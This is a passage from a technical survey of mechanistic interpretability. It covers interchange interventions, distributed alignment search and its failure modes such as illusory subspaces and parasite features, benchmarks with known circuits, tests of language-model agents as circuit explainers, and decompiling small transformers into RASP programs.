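| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Ordinary sums | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

The first two columns come from just before the layer's feedforward part, and the last column from just after it. The IIA for the starting month was about 80 points lower after the feedforward part, which suggests that the model combines the two inputs there. In ordinary sums, the two numbers were already harder to separate before the feedforward part.

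These scores don't show which program the model uses, because both programs give February. To find out, Feucht and colleagues took the answer's activations from a question such as "What is six months after August?" and put them into an ordinary addition problem. In more than 60% of these swaps, the model wrote either the predicted sum, such as 14 (8 + 6), or that sum plus 100, such as 114. Activations that contained only "February" would not explain an answer of 14. The model also wrote different numbers for sums of 3 and 15, although both correspond to March.

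The extra 100 is odd, but Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model may not represent the hundreds digit in these questions, since it never needs one. The result is still strong evidence for addition, because the two programs make different predictions in this case. The swaps also worked in the other direction. Activations from "6+8=" made the model answer a month question with February, and such swaps succeeded at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours. For months, this was about as often as the model normally answered these questions correctly.

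The method also helped explain the model's mistakes. When the model gave the wrong month for a question such as twenty months after October, swapping the activations into a sum still produced the correct total (30 in this example) in 63% of cases. The model had often added correctly but then failed to convert the total into a month.

Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in layer 18. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while setting all the layer's other neurons to zero reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups that respond at regular intervals, such as every 2, 5 or 10. These intervals suit base-10 addition but not a cycle of 12 months or 7 days.

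The evidence for weekdays is weaker. Swaps from weekday questions into sums gave totals four too high, as if Monday were day 5 instead of day 1. Feucht and colleagues adopted that numbering after seeing the results, and in another experiment they got the most consistent results by counting Saturday as 0. They acknowledge that they don't understand how the model numbers the days. They also did not trace how it converts 14 into February, and studied only one model.

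### Finding the right site

DAS finds the best directions at a given site, but the researcher still has to choose the site. Feucht and colleagues trained DAS at every layer, for several values of $k$, for each variable and each task. This takes a lot of compute in large models.

Chang and colleagues' method, PLOT, narrows the search first. Using many pairs of inputs, it records both how swaps of each program variable change the program's output and how swaps at each candidate site change the network's output for the same pairs. It then uses optimal transport, a mathematical technique for matching two collections with the least total mismatch, to pair the variables with the sites that have the most similar effects. It can start with whole layers and then look at smaller parts of the best ones. The researcher can use the sites it finds directly or run DAS only there.

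| Task and network | Full DAS | PLOT alone | DAS guided by PLOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical equality, small network | 99.7% in 184 seconds | 99.3% in 4 seconds | not reported |
| Binary addition, small recurrent network | 99.1% in 55 seconds | 93.6% in 20 seconds | 99.1% in 15 seconds |
| Multiple-choice questions, Gemma-2-2B | 89.6% in 510 minutes | 86.1% in 68 minutes | 87.5% in 25 minutes |

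The percentages are average IIA, and those for PLOT alone use its best version for each task. On Gemma-2-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, guided DAS was about 20 times faster than the full search and lost about two points of accuracy. Chang and colleagues note that a high IIA supports a match on the pairs tested but doesn't prove that the program is an exact abstraction of the network.

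Muratore and Mathis reduce the work of writing a complete program in advance. The researcher lists the possible answers and states which one a swap should produce. For a multiple-choice question, the possible answers are the four labels, and a swap should make the base take the position of the source's answer. The method gets the rest from the model's own probabilities, so the researcher doesn't need to know the correct answers. On a standard benchmark, it did about as well as DAS with the same amount of data and training. But it only locates a variable and doesn't test any particular account of how the network computes it.

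### Comparing the internal states directly

IIA measures only how a network's internal states affect the output. In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024) propose a criterion that also compares the states themselves. They adapt it from abstract interpretation, a technique for analysing software that replaces a program's exact states with simpler, approximate ones.

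Their criterion needs two translations at each step $i$. The function $\alpha_i$ turns the network's activations into the program's symbols, and $\gamma_i$ turns symbols back into activations. Let $t_{\le i}$ be the network's first $i$ steps, $t_{>i}$ the rest of the network, and $h_{\le i}$ the program's first $i$ steps. Two of the four conditions are

$$\Pr\left[\alpha_i(t_{\le i}(x)) = h_{\le i}(\alpha_0(x))\right] \ge 1-\varepsilon,$$

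$$\Pr\left[t(x) = t_{>i}\big(\gamma_i(h_{\le i}(\alpha_0(x)))\big)\right] \ge 1-\varepsilon.$$

The first condition requires the program to predict the network's internal state with an error rate of at most $\varepsilon$. The second requires the network to give the same answer when the program's state replaces its own. The other two make the same comparisons for each step alone, starting from the network's actual state before that step. Both kinds of comparison are necessary because small errors at each step can add up.

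Palumbo and colleagues tested the criterion on a two-layer transformer they had trained to solve 2-SAT problems. A 2-SAT problem asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses, such as "($x_0$ or $x_1$) and ($x_1$ or not $x_2$)". Their problems had ten clauses and up to five variables, and the network was 99.76% accurate. They proposed that the first layer parses the formula into a list of clauses, and the second evaluates the formula with different sets of values. In their account, each of 34 neurons activates on formulas that certain sets of values satisfy, and the network outputs "satisfiable" if any of them is active.

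They described the neurons in two ways. In the simple description, a neuron is active if any set of values on its list satisfies the formula. The more detailed one uses a decision tree for each neuron, which can also represent cases where satisfying the formula in a certain way makes the neuron less active.

| Error rate | Simple description | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting which neurons are active | 30.9% | 18.2% |
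| Changing the network's answer when substituted | 0.3% | 1.3% |

The simple description preserved the network's answers better but predicted its internal state much less accurately, so it would have scored higher on a test of outputs alone. This is good evidence that comparing internal states can reveal errors that an output test misses.

However, the results depend heavily on the choice of translations. When Palumbo and colleagues substituted the program's state, they had to set active neurons to values above the threshold for counting as active. Without that adjustment, the substitution changed the network's answer on 13.5% of formulas for the simple description and 24.9% for the decision trees.

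The choice mattered even more in a second network, which added numbers and gave the remainder after division by 113. Because its internal states were continuous numbers, the researchers had to decide when two states counted as the same. When they rounded the second step's values to one decimal place, the program's state never matched the network's. When they treated states as the same if they had the same effect on later steps, the match was perfect on the test data. But that rule again judges internal states by their effects, the limitation of IIA that the criterion was meant to avoid.

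## Can a wrong algorithm pass the test?

Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) depends only on the outputs after a swap, so a program the network doesn't run may also get a high score.

### Many explanations of one small network

Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could list every circuit instead of searching for the most promising ones.

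Several programs compute XOR. One works out "A or B" and "A and B", and answers "true" if the first holds and the second doesn't. Another works out "A but not B" and "B but not A", and answers "true" if either holds. These programs have different intermediate variables, so one might expect a network to match only one of them.

Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate programs, and both reached an IIA of 100%. They found 159 perfect matches when they counted each placement of the variables separately. They also tried finding circuits first, by deleting parts of the network and running what remained on its own, and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. On average, each circuit's neurons could be consistently interpreted as logic gates in 536 ways.

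A neuron can be interpreted as computing different functions, depending on which activations the researcher counts as true. Suppose its activation is 0 when inputs A and B are both false, 1 when only one is true and 2 when both are true. The neuron computes "A or B" if the researcher counts 1 and 2 as true, and "A and B" if the researcher counts only 2 as true.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the width of the hidden layers rose from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Networks that had to compute several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, though the number showed no clear further drop beyond four gates.

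These counts exaggerate the disagreement somewhat, because Méloux and colleagues count the same program in two places as two incompatible explanations. XOR also has only four inputs, apart from added noise, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. However, the problem persisted in a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced those layers' output.

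One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it predicts the network's behaviour and helps people control it. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make the same predictions. This standard is reasonable for many purposes, but accepting it means giving up the claim that the network runs one program and not the other. Méloux and colleagues also considered choosing the simplest explanation, but in their experiments this did not narrow the candidates to one.

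### Swaps that use an inactive direction

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a different problem, in which the swap itself creates the effect that the researcher is looking for. Their simplest example is a network that copies a number $x$ from input to output through three hidden units:

$$h_1 = x, \qquad h_2 = 0, \qquad h_3 = x, \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3.$$

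Only $h_3$ carries the number to the output. The unit $h_1$ varies with the input but has no effect on the output, while $h_2$ could affect the output but is always 0. Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5.

| Run | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Source | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Base with $h_3$ from the source | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Base after a swap along the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$ | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
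| Base with both $h_1$ and $h_2$ from the source | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The swap in the fourth row gives the predicted output without touching $h_3$. The two inputs differ in $h_1$, and moving along the halfway direction turns part of that difference into a change in $h_2$, which would never change in a normal run.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar direction in GPT-2 small, on the task of choosing the name that appears only once. They used distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for a direction that represented whether the first or second name was repeated. They searched a feedforward layer between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, where Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution to the task. This layer computes 3,072 numbers and reduces them to 768, so at least three quarters of the dimensions have no effect on its output. Many directions could therefore act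 like $h_1$.

Swapping the learned direction removed 47% of the right name's lead over the wrong one, while swapping the whole layer's activations increased the lead by 8%. When Makelov and colleagues left out the part of the direction that has no effect on the layer's output, swapping the rest removed only 14% of the lead. A direction in the residual stream that they consider genuine kept most of its effect under the same check, removing 141% of the lead before it and 128% after. A figure above 100% means that the wrong name overtook the right one.

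The false direction would have failed a test based on IIA, since it made the model choose the other name in only 4% of swaps. Makelov and colleagues argue that reducing the lead by nearly half still matters, because several components usually contribute to the same signal.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues published a reply in 2024. According to *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), Wu and Geiger's group argued that a direction the network really uses may also have a part that later computation ignores, so finding such a part doesn't prove an illusion. Méloux and colleagues report that the group also defended DAS on the practical ground that its explanations still predict and control behaviour.

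The first argument is partly convincing. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the labels in the three-unit network are artificial, because rotating its hidden units can make the "illusory" direction the genuine one. But the argument doesn't explain why one direction in GPT-2 had a much larger effect than the whole layer that contains it. The layer might contain two real signals that normally cancel out. Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely, because their results suggest that almost every feedforward layer between two communicating components would need such a pair.

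*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains how part of a state can have a larger effect than the whole state. If a researcher splits a state into parts at right angles to each other, their effects add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest of the state moves the output in the opposite direction. In the three-unit network, the swap along $h_3$ changes the output by 4, the swap along the halfway direction also changes it by 4, and the swap along the remaining direction changes it by −4. The total is 4, the same as for the whole hidden state.

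DAS tends to find such parts because its usual training objective keeps rewarding larger effects. In the simplest case, where the output responds to the same direction for every pair of inputs, the largest possible effect depends on the angle $\theta$ between that direction and the average change in the state:

$$\frac{\text{largest effect of one direction}}{\text{effect of the whole state}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right).$$

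At 60 degrees the ratio is 1.5, and at 80 degrees it is about 3.4. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model judging film reviews, the learned direction changed the answer three times as much as the whole state did. Tanyel and Ayvaz then trained DAS to match the whole state's effect instead of maximising the direction's own effect. Across 14 models, this removed most of the excess just before the output, which is strong evidence that the excess came mainly from the training objective.

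### Alignment maps that do the work themselves

The definition of causal abstraction allows any invertible alignment map, not only rotations. Sutter and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, without further restrictions, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs that task.

The proof requires five assumptions. The set of possible inputs must be countable, as it is for finite strings of text. Different inputs must produce different activations at every layer. For each possible output, every layer must have some activations that lead to it. The network must have enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the program's variables with at least one neuron to spare in each layer. Finally, the network must give the right answers when nobody intervenes. The theorem covers swaps that use values from real inputs, which are the swaps that IIA measures.

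These assumptions are fairly weak. For example, Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random weights almost always satisfy the second, if we ignore numerical rounding.

The reply counter in ELIZA illustrates how the proof works. In the two conversations used before, the base is about a garden and has the counter at 1, while the source is about the sea and has the counter at 2. Every conversation has its own activations, so an unrestricted map can identify the entire conversation from them, like a lookup table. It can put the counter in one coordinate and information about the rest of the conversation in the others. After the swap, the coordinates represent a conversation about a garden with the counter at 2. The map can then convert these coordinates into activations that make the network write "Why do you remember the garden just now?" The program predicts this reply, but the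 map has done the program's calculation.

Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps, using neural networks that can run in reverse. They tested the name task on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The program's one variable recorded whether the two names appeared in the same order in both parts of the sentence. With a sufficiently flexible map, IIA was 100% even for models with random weights, which could not do the task and so did not meet the theorem's last assumption.

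The map needed for high IIA became simpler as training proceeded. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect IIA from the start. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect IIA only later. A rotation came close to perfect IIA only in the fully trained model, and its IIA rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy.

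This pattern suggests that training organises the information into a form that simple maps can use. Sutter and colleagues find that interpretation appealing but say they can't formally justify it. With rotations, IIA was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so even a simple map may have learned part of the task.

A proof that a map exists does not guarantee that anyone can learn it from data. On the hierarchical equality task, one of three programs stayed at an IIA of about 50% with every kind of map tested, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the limited capacity of their maps. The learned maps for the name task also failed when the test sentences used names absent from the training sentences. The theorem therefore makes a high IIA meaningless only when the researcher neither limits the map nor requires it to generalise.

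But limiting the map requires an assumption about how networks represent information. The dilemma in the paper's title is that researchers who allow only rotations may miss a variable that the network represents in a more complicated way, while those who allow any map may find a variable that the network doesn't use.

### Parasite features

Linear maps are enough to produce the false matches in *Parasite Features*. A parasite feature combines a direction in a network's activations that distinguishes between two kinds of input with an unrelated direction that changes the output.

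For example, a language model that handles English grammar correctly should continue both "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter" with "is". Suppose someone adds a neuron that has the value −1 for men and 1 for women, but no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything the model writes. Suppose also that the model represents grammatical number along another direction, and gives "are" a higher probability than "is" when the value along that direction is above 0. For both of these sentences, the value is −0.5. These values for grammatical number are invented.

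| Run | Gender neuron | Grammatical number | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base: "The man next to the counter" | −1 | −0.5 | is |
| Source: "The woman next to the counter" | 1 | −0.5 | is |
| Base with both values from the source | 1 | −0.5 | is |
| Base after a swap along the direction halfway between the two | 0 | 0.5 | are |

The swap turned a difference in gender into a change in number, but the model itself contains no connection between the two. A researcher who saw only the last row might wrongly conclude that the model uses the subject's gender to choose between singular and plural verbs.

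In general, a swap of one variable under a linear map has the form

$$h = h_b + \big(r \cdot (h_s - h_b)\big)\,w,$$

where $r$ is the direction that measures the difference between source and base, and $w$ is the direction in which the swap changes the base. In a rotation, $r$ and $w$ are the same. A general linear map lets them differ, and $w$ can be long enough to turn a small difference in gender into a large change in number.

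Sutter, Yao and colleagues proved that a linear map can create a parasite feature whenever three conditions hold. One direction must cleanly separate the two kinds of input, and moving far enough along another must reliably change the output. Inputs of the same kind must also lie close enough together that swapping between two of them doesn't accidentally change the output. A similar theorem holds for rotations, but it requires the two kinds of input to be further apart.

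This problem is broader than the one Makelov and colleagues found, because neither direction has to be inactive or disconnected. The model may normally use both, as English models do with gender and number. The state after the swap may even resemble one that the model reaches with other sentences.

#### Gender and verbs

The researchers tested the gender example on real language models without adding any neurons. They compared rotations with more flexible maps, which rotate the activations and then apply a linear transformation to two of the coordinates. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best swap multiplied the odds of the requested verb form by about 8 with a rotation and by about 17 with a more flexible map. In Pythia-1B, a more flexible map multiplied the odds by about 74 for actual agreement in number, such as "key" with "is" and "keys" with "are".

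#### Carrying the one

Nobody would seriously propose that English verbs agree with gender, so the false match is harmless. The second experiment tested a more plausible program. In their benchmark, Mueller and colleagues had suggested that a language model might add two-digit numbers by keeping a variable for whether to carry a one. The sum 27 + 64 requires a carry, but 18 + 11 does not. If the researcher replaces the carry variable in the first sum with the one from the second, the answer should change from 91 to 81.

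Llama-3.1-8B answers more than 99% of such sums correctly. Searching it with rotations did not reveal a carry variable, but searching with the slightly more flexible maps did. But the same kind of map could also make the "carry" add or subtract any number from 1 to 9 instead of 10, with success in at least 96.6% of swaps for every number. No sensible method of addition has a carry that adds 7, so the success with 10 is very weak evidence that Llama uses the proposed variable.

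The researchers then removed the two dimensions they had found with the map. Llama's accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.1% after removing two random dimensions. Together with the results for other numbers, this is strong evidence that the match was false. It doesn't prove that the two dimensions had no role in addition, because other parts of the model might have compensated, and it doesn't rule out a carry variable in some other form.

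It is harder to say in general when two directions are unrelated. Sutter, Yao and colleagues offer two signs: the directions represent conceptually separate things, or moving along one doesn't change how the other affects the output. They don't claim either sign is necessary, so some cases will remain a matter of judgement.

### Which checks catch these errors?

Restricting the map to rotations prevents it from working as a lookup table, and would have avoided the false carry variable in Llama. But Makelov and colleagues found their illusory direction with a rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, rotations connected gender to verb number about as well as more flexible maps did: rotations multiplied the odds by about 13, and the flexible maps by about 12. The XOR network had multiple explanations even without a learned map.

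Researchers can also run the same search on a control model with random weights. If the control scores as well as the trained model, the score is no evidence of what the trained model learned. This control would have exposed the flexible maps in the name task. It is less likely to expose a parasite feature, because the directions that a parasite combines may exist only after training. A better control for parasites is to keep the trained model and test an absurd program, such as addition with a carry of 7.

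Held-out inputs give mixed results. The flexible maps failed on new names, but a parasite in another experiment on Llama-3.1-8B still worked on new words. Sutter, Yao and colleagues trained a map to connect the topic of a review with its sentiment, so that swapping in a different topic would change whether Llama called the review positive or negative. The training sentences used words such as "movie" and "meal", and the test sentences used words such as "concert" and "breakfast". On the new words, the swaps still multiplied the odds of the requested answer by about 37. A parasite feature can generalise well because the two directions it combines are both real.

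The most useful evidence therefore shows independently that the network connects the two directions. Swapping the whole state can provide some of this evidence, because it transfers everything the network computed at that site and involves no training. In the gender example, the verb stays singular after the swap, which exposes the false match. This check suits tasks where the swap should produce the source's own answer. It is less helpful for the carry variable, because swapping the whole state could also transfer the digits of the other sum.

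Removing the proposed variable is another useful check, though neither check is conclusive alone. When Feucht and colleagues switched off the neurons they had linked to addition, Llama became much worse at ordinary sums, but removing the false carry variable made little difference.

For ELIZA's reply counter, an IIA of 94% with a rotation would support the fairly limited claim that the site contains information distinguishing the counter's values, and that a specific change there usually makes the network use the predicted rule. A researcher would need further evidence to show that the network itself uses this information as a counter. The method should fail on an untrained network and on an absurd program that chooses the rule by the first letter of the conversation. Removing the direction should also disrupt the order of the replies. Friedman and colleagues' edits to earlier replies already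 provide some independent evidence, because they required no alignment map.

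## Can a program be read out of a trained network?

A researcher who tests a network against a program has to think of the program first. Deriving the program from the trained network would be more useful, but the result is hard to check because nobody knows which program an ordinary network runs, if it runs one at all. Researchers have therefore built networks whose programs they know and used them to test interpretability methods.

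### Networks with known programs

*Tracr* introduced a compiler of the same name that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. The compiler first lists every value each variable in the program could take, which is possible because the vocabulary and input length are limited. It then converts the operations one by one into feedforward layers and attention heads. Each variable gets its own dimensions in the residual stream.

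The compiled network that computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x" has 14 numbers at each position. Twelve hold the input, one records whether the current token is "x", and one holds the fraction. Because this layout is known, a researcher can verify whether an interpretability method has correctly found where the network checks for "x".

Most of a compiled network's weights are zero, whereas ordinary training spreads a computation over many non-zero weights. Trained networks are also thought to store more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap. A method might therefore work on compiled networks only because they are so simple, and *Tracr* treats success on them as a minimum requirement.

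Tracr's developers tried to make the networks more realistic by training a projection that compressed the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The "x" program still worked with six dimensions instead of 14. A compressed sorting network was also almost perfectly accurate, but its layers' outputs no longer closely matched the original's, so the original program was no longer an exact description of the network. The original network had used a separate dimension for each position a number could move to, while the compressed one seemed to represent the position as a single number.

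Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, instead trained new transformers to follow known programs. They assigned each of a program's operations to an attention head or feedforward layer. During training, they made the same interchange interventions on the program and the network, and penalised the network when the outputs differed. An earlier version of this training never intervened on components without an assigned operation, and these components often ended up doing part of the work. The stricter version also swaps the activations of each unassigned component $U$ and penalises any change from the correct answer $y_b$:

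$$\sum_{b,s}\mathrm{Loss}\big(y_b,\ \mathcal{N}_{U\leftarrow U(s)}(b)\big).$$

The benchmark contains 86 small transformers, 85 based on Tracr programs and one on a simplified version of the circuit for indirect object identification. Gupta and colleagues plotted the weights of one example, and their distribution was much like that of an ordinarily trained network. Components outside the circuits had no effect under mean ablation, but some did under zero ablation. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the circuits given as correct answers may therefore not be entirely accurate, though they also consider zero ablation unreliable.

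Two methods of finding circuits had looked about equally good on circuits found by hand, but one was clearly better on InterpBench. The better method tests connections by swapping activations. The other learns which components to switch off by following gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes. The benchmark's networks had unusually small gradients, possibly because of how Gupta and colleagues trained them, so the comparison may have been unfair to the gradient-based method.

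### Language models as circuit explainers

After finding a circuit, researchers still have to explain it. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could explain 84 InterpBench circuits with 163 components in total. They left out indirect object identification because a model might remember the published answer.

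An agent (a language model that could write and run code) received each network, its circuit and some example inputs and outputs. For each component, it made observations, proposed a hypothesis and tested it by intervening on the network, with up to three attempts. It then described the component and chose one of five general roles for it. Finally, it stated the task of the whole circuit.

| Model | Correct role | Description score (0 to 1) | Correct task | Code that ran without errors |
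|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The scores for roles are less impressive than they look, because 72 of the 163 components had the same role, and an agent that always gave that answer would have scored 44%. The descriptions are a better test, and even the best models often got them partly or completely wrong.

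The stronger models usually proposed hypotheses that fitted their observations, but had more trouble testing them. GPT-5.4 planned the soundest tests, but almost half of its code failed, whereas Claude's code nearly always ran.

An agent could also identify the task without finding the mechanism. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, running on the same Claude model as the structured agent. Claude Code identified the task equally often, but intervened on the network in only 15 cases. In four cases it worked out the task from the examples without loading the network.

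The ranking changed on a circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model. Claude correctly described eight of the circuit's ten components, GPT-5.4 six, and Gemini only one. Gemini often assumed that a component caused the answer because its activations were correlated with the answer. Good results on small artificial circuits may therefore not carry over to real ones.

### Translating an ordinary transformer into code

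A network can be trained in a form that converts easily into code, so that it doesn't have to be explained afterwards. *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) did this by restricting attention and the network's internal variables to discrete choices. *Adaptive Transformer Programs* (2025) and the Discrete Transformer (2026) developed the idea further. But these networks are specially designed, so their programs don't show what an ordinary transformer learns.

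In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) started with GPT-2-type transformers trained in the standard way. Their method translates the whole network into a program and then removes as much of the program as possible. They call this decompiling, after the software technique of recovering source code from a finished program.

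The target language, D-RASP, has the same basic operations as RASP, but its select operation gives scores instead of yes-or-no answers. As in RASP, a program starts with the tokens and their positions. The select operation compares a variable $v_q$ at the current position $i$ with a variable $v_k$ at position $j$:

$$\alpha(i,j) = v_q(i)^{\top} A\, v_k(j).$$

The matrix $A$ contains a score for every pair of values. For example, if both variables are tokens and $A$ has high scores only on its diagonal, the operation selects earlier copies of the current token. After a softmax, the aggregate operation uses these scores to average a variable. A final operation, project, converts variables into scores for the next token.

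The translation works by multiplying out the network's formulas. The first layer's input vector is the sum of a token part and a position part. An attention score multiplies a query by a key, so it splits into four terms: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. Each term becomes a separate select operation, whose matrix $A$ comes directly from the network's weights. The head's output also splits into an average of tokens and an average of positions. Repeating this for every layer gives one variable for each route that information can take through the attention heads. Most of the matrices then refer to tokens and positions, which a person can interpret, rather than to the network's arbitrary internal dimensions.

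Layer normalisation, a step that rescales the vector at each position, gets in the way. It divides the vector by its own standard deviation, which depends on all the parts at once, so the parts no longer separate. Huang and colleagues therefore assume that fixed numbers can replace this division with almost no effect on the network's behaviour:

$$\frac{x-\bar{x}}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(x)+\epsilon}}\,\gamma+\beta \;\longrightarrow\; (x-\bar{x})\,\gamma'+\beta.$$

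Here $\bar{x}$ and $\sigma(x)$ are the vector's mean and standard deviation, $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned weights, and $\gamma'$ contains the new fixed numbers. Huang and colleagues proved that if this linear layer-norm assumption holds exactly, some D-RASP program produces exactly the same outputs as the transformer.

### Cutting the program down

The full program is usually far too long to read. With four heads in each layer, the number of variables can grow tenfold per layer, from 2 at the input to 20,000 after four layers. Each head also needs a select operation for every pair of variables it receives. The full program for one four-layer network, trained to find the most frequent letter in a string, has 16,201,616 lines.

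Huang and colleagues avoid writing out all these lines by pruning in stages. They first remove whole connections between components, then split the remaining connections into separate routes and prune those, and finally prune individual select operations. At each stage, they use a training procedure to remove as much as possible while keeping the outputs close to the original network's. The procedure usually replaces a removed input with a learned constant. It also learns the fixed numbers for layer normalisation.

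The method then simplifies the remaining operations. Where possible, it replaces a matrix with a simple rule from a library, such as "select the same token" or "select the previous position", and a feedforward layer with a function such as "keep only the largest value". In the published programs, the library covered 34% of select operations, 30% of project operations and 19% of feedforward operations. A person has to interpret the rest from the operations' numerical values or from examples of their inputs and outputs.

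Decompilation counts as successful if the program matches the network on at least 90% of inputs. To match on an input, the program must make the same prediction as the network at every position that counted in training. The program is compared with the network, not the correct answers, so a good program should reproduce the network's mistakes too. The threshold still allows a fair amount of disagreement, and the final simplifications reduced the match to 86% and 80% in two of the published programs.

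The method reduced the program for finding the most frequent letter from 16,201,616 lines to three. The shorter program averages the tokens so far to get each letter's share of the string, uses these shares as scores, and turns the scores into a prediction. For a one-layer network on the same task, the program started at 56 lines and ended up equivalent, so the method found the same algorithm in two networks of very different sizes.

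### A program for copying

The program for copying a string of different numbers is almost as short. Suppose the input is 7, 3, 9, followed by a separator, and the network has already copied the 7.

| Token | Start | 7 | 3 | 9 | Separator | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token before it | none | Start | 7 | 3 | 9 | Separator |

1. The first select operation picks the previous position.
2. The first aggregate operation copies the token from that position, which produces the second row of the table.
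3. The second select operation looks for a position where the second row matches the current token. The current token is 7, so it picks the position of the 3.
4. The second aggregate operation copies the token at that position, 3.
5. A project operation gives this token a high score as the next output.
6. A constant gives the end marker a moderate score, so that it wins when there is nothing left to copy.
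7. A softmax turns the scores into the final prediction.

The separator needs a special rule to select the first number. After the network copies the 9, the match leads to the separator instead of a number, so the network outputs the end marker.

This is the induction head again, but the method recovered it from the weights without anyone proposing it first. The program copies by content, so it works only if every number is different.

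Huang and colleagues also trained networks on strings where single tokens could repeat but pairs of neighbouring tokens could not. They decompiled one of them at two points in training. The earlier program matches the current token and the previous token separately and adds the two scores, so a position that matches both scores highest. The later program first uses a feedforward layer to combine three neighbouring tokens into one variable. Both versions of the network were more than 99% accurate on long strings, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the change.

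### Which networks have short programs?

Huang and colleagues expected their method to work mainly on networks capable of length generalisation, which means behaving correctly on inputs longer than any seen in training. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* had proposed that transformers generalise this way when a short RASP program can solve the task. To test the connection, Huang and colleagues trained small networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens, tested them on inputs of up to 150, and kept the network that generalised best for each task.

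| Tasks | Number of tasks | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks, network generalised | 8 | 8 |
| Algorithmic tasks, network did not generalise | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages, network generalised | 14 | 9 |
| Formal languages, network did not generalise | 3 | 0 |

The eight algorithmic successes included sorting, counting and copying. The three failures were binary addition, deciding whether the number of ones is even, and copying strings with many repetitions. In the formal-language tasks, the network had to list every symbol that could come next in a string that follows certain rules, such as correctly nested brackets. Some of the successes on these tasks were trivial. For strings made only of ones, the program gives the same answer at every position, and two other programs only look up which symbols can follow the current symbol.

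The connection was looser when Huang and colleagues trained ten networks on each of the eight algorithmic tasks, changing only the random seed. On one task, none of the ten networks generalised to longer inputs, but two could still be decompiled. On another, all ten generalised but only seven could be decompiled. A network that generalises to longer inputs is therefore more likely to yield a short program, but neither property guarantees the other.

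### What does a failure mean?

Huang and colleagues argue that when a network does not generalise, it probably relies on a collection of heuristics, and there is no short program to find. Some of their evidence supports this. Even when they kept the original layer normalisation, they could not remove much from most of these networks without changing the predictions.

Decompilation may also have failed because the program had to match the network's erratic answers on long inputs. To test this, Huang and colleagues took six networks that were almost perfect on inputs of up to 50 tokens but did badly on longer ones, and repeated the process using only the shorter inputs. Decompilation then worked for three of the networks but still failed for the other three, despite their near-perfect accuracy on these inputs.

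The five formal languages on which the network generalised but decompilation failed are harder to explain. All five networks were perfectly accurate on the long inputs, and the linear layer-norm assumption held for none of them. One task was to recognise brackets nested up to three deep. The method had found programs for depths of two, four and twelve, so transformers can learn short programs for this kind of task. We can't tell from the failure whether the network for depth three learned something else or runs a similar program that depends on layer normalisation.

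Another of the five languages requires strings to end in a 0 followed by any number of 2s. Earlier work had shown that C-RASP, a close relative of D-RASP, cannot express this rule, which suggested that a short program was unlikely. A failed decompilation therefore shows only that this method found no short program of this kind, and other evidence is needed to determine whether one exists.

A successful decompilation is stronger evidence than a good match with a program that someone guessed, because the search starts from the network's own weights and follows specific routes through it. It isn't proof, though, because the method fits new functions to replace some feedforward layers and chooses constants to preserve the output, so parts of the final program may not correspond to anything in the network. The decompiled networks were also small, with at most four layers and four heads per layer,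 and each did a single task. The ELIZA networks were larger and had to combine several mechanisms.

### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

Sometimes it's enough to know that two networks use the same algorithm, even if nobody can say what it is. A researcher could then study a small network and apply the findings to a larger one. Sun and Toneva developed a test for whether two networks share an algorithm, and the scores given earlier for sorting and counting networks come from that test.

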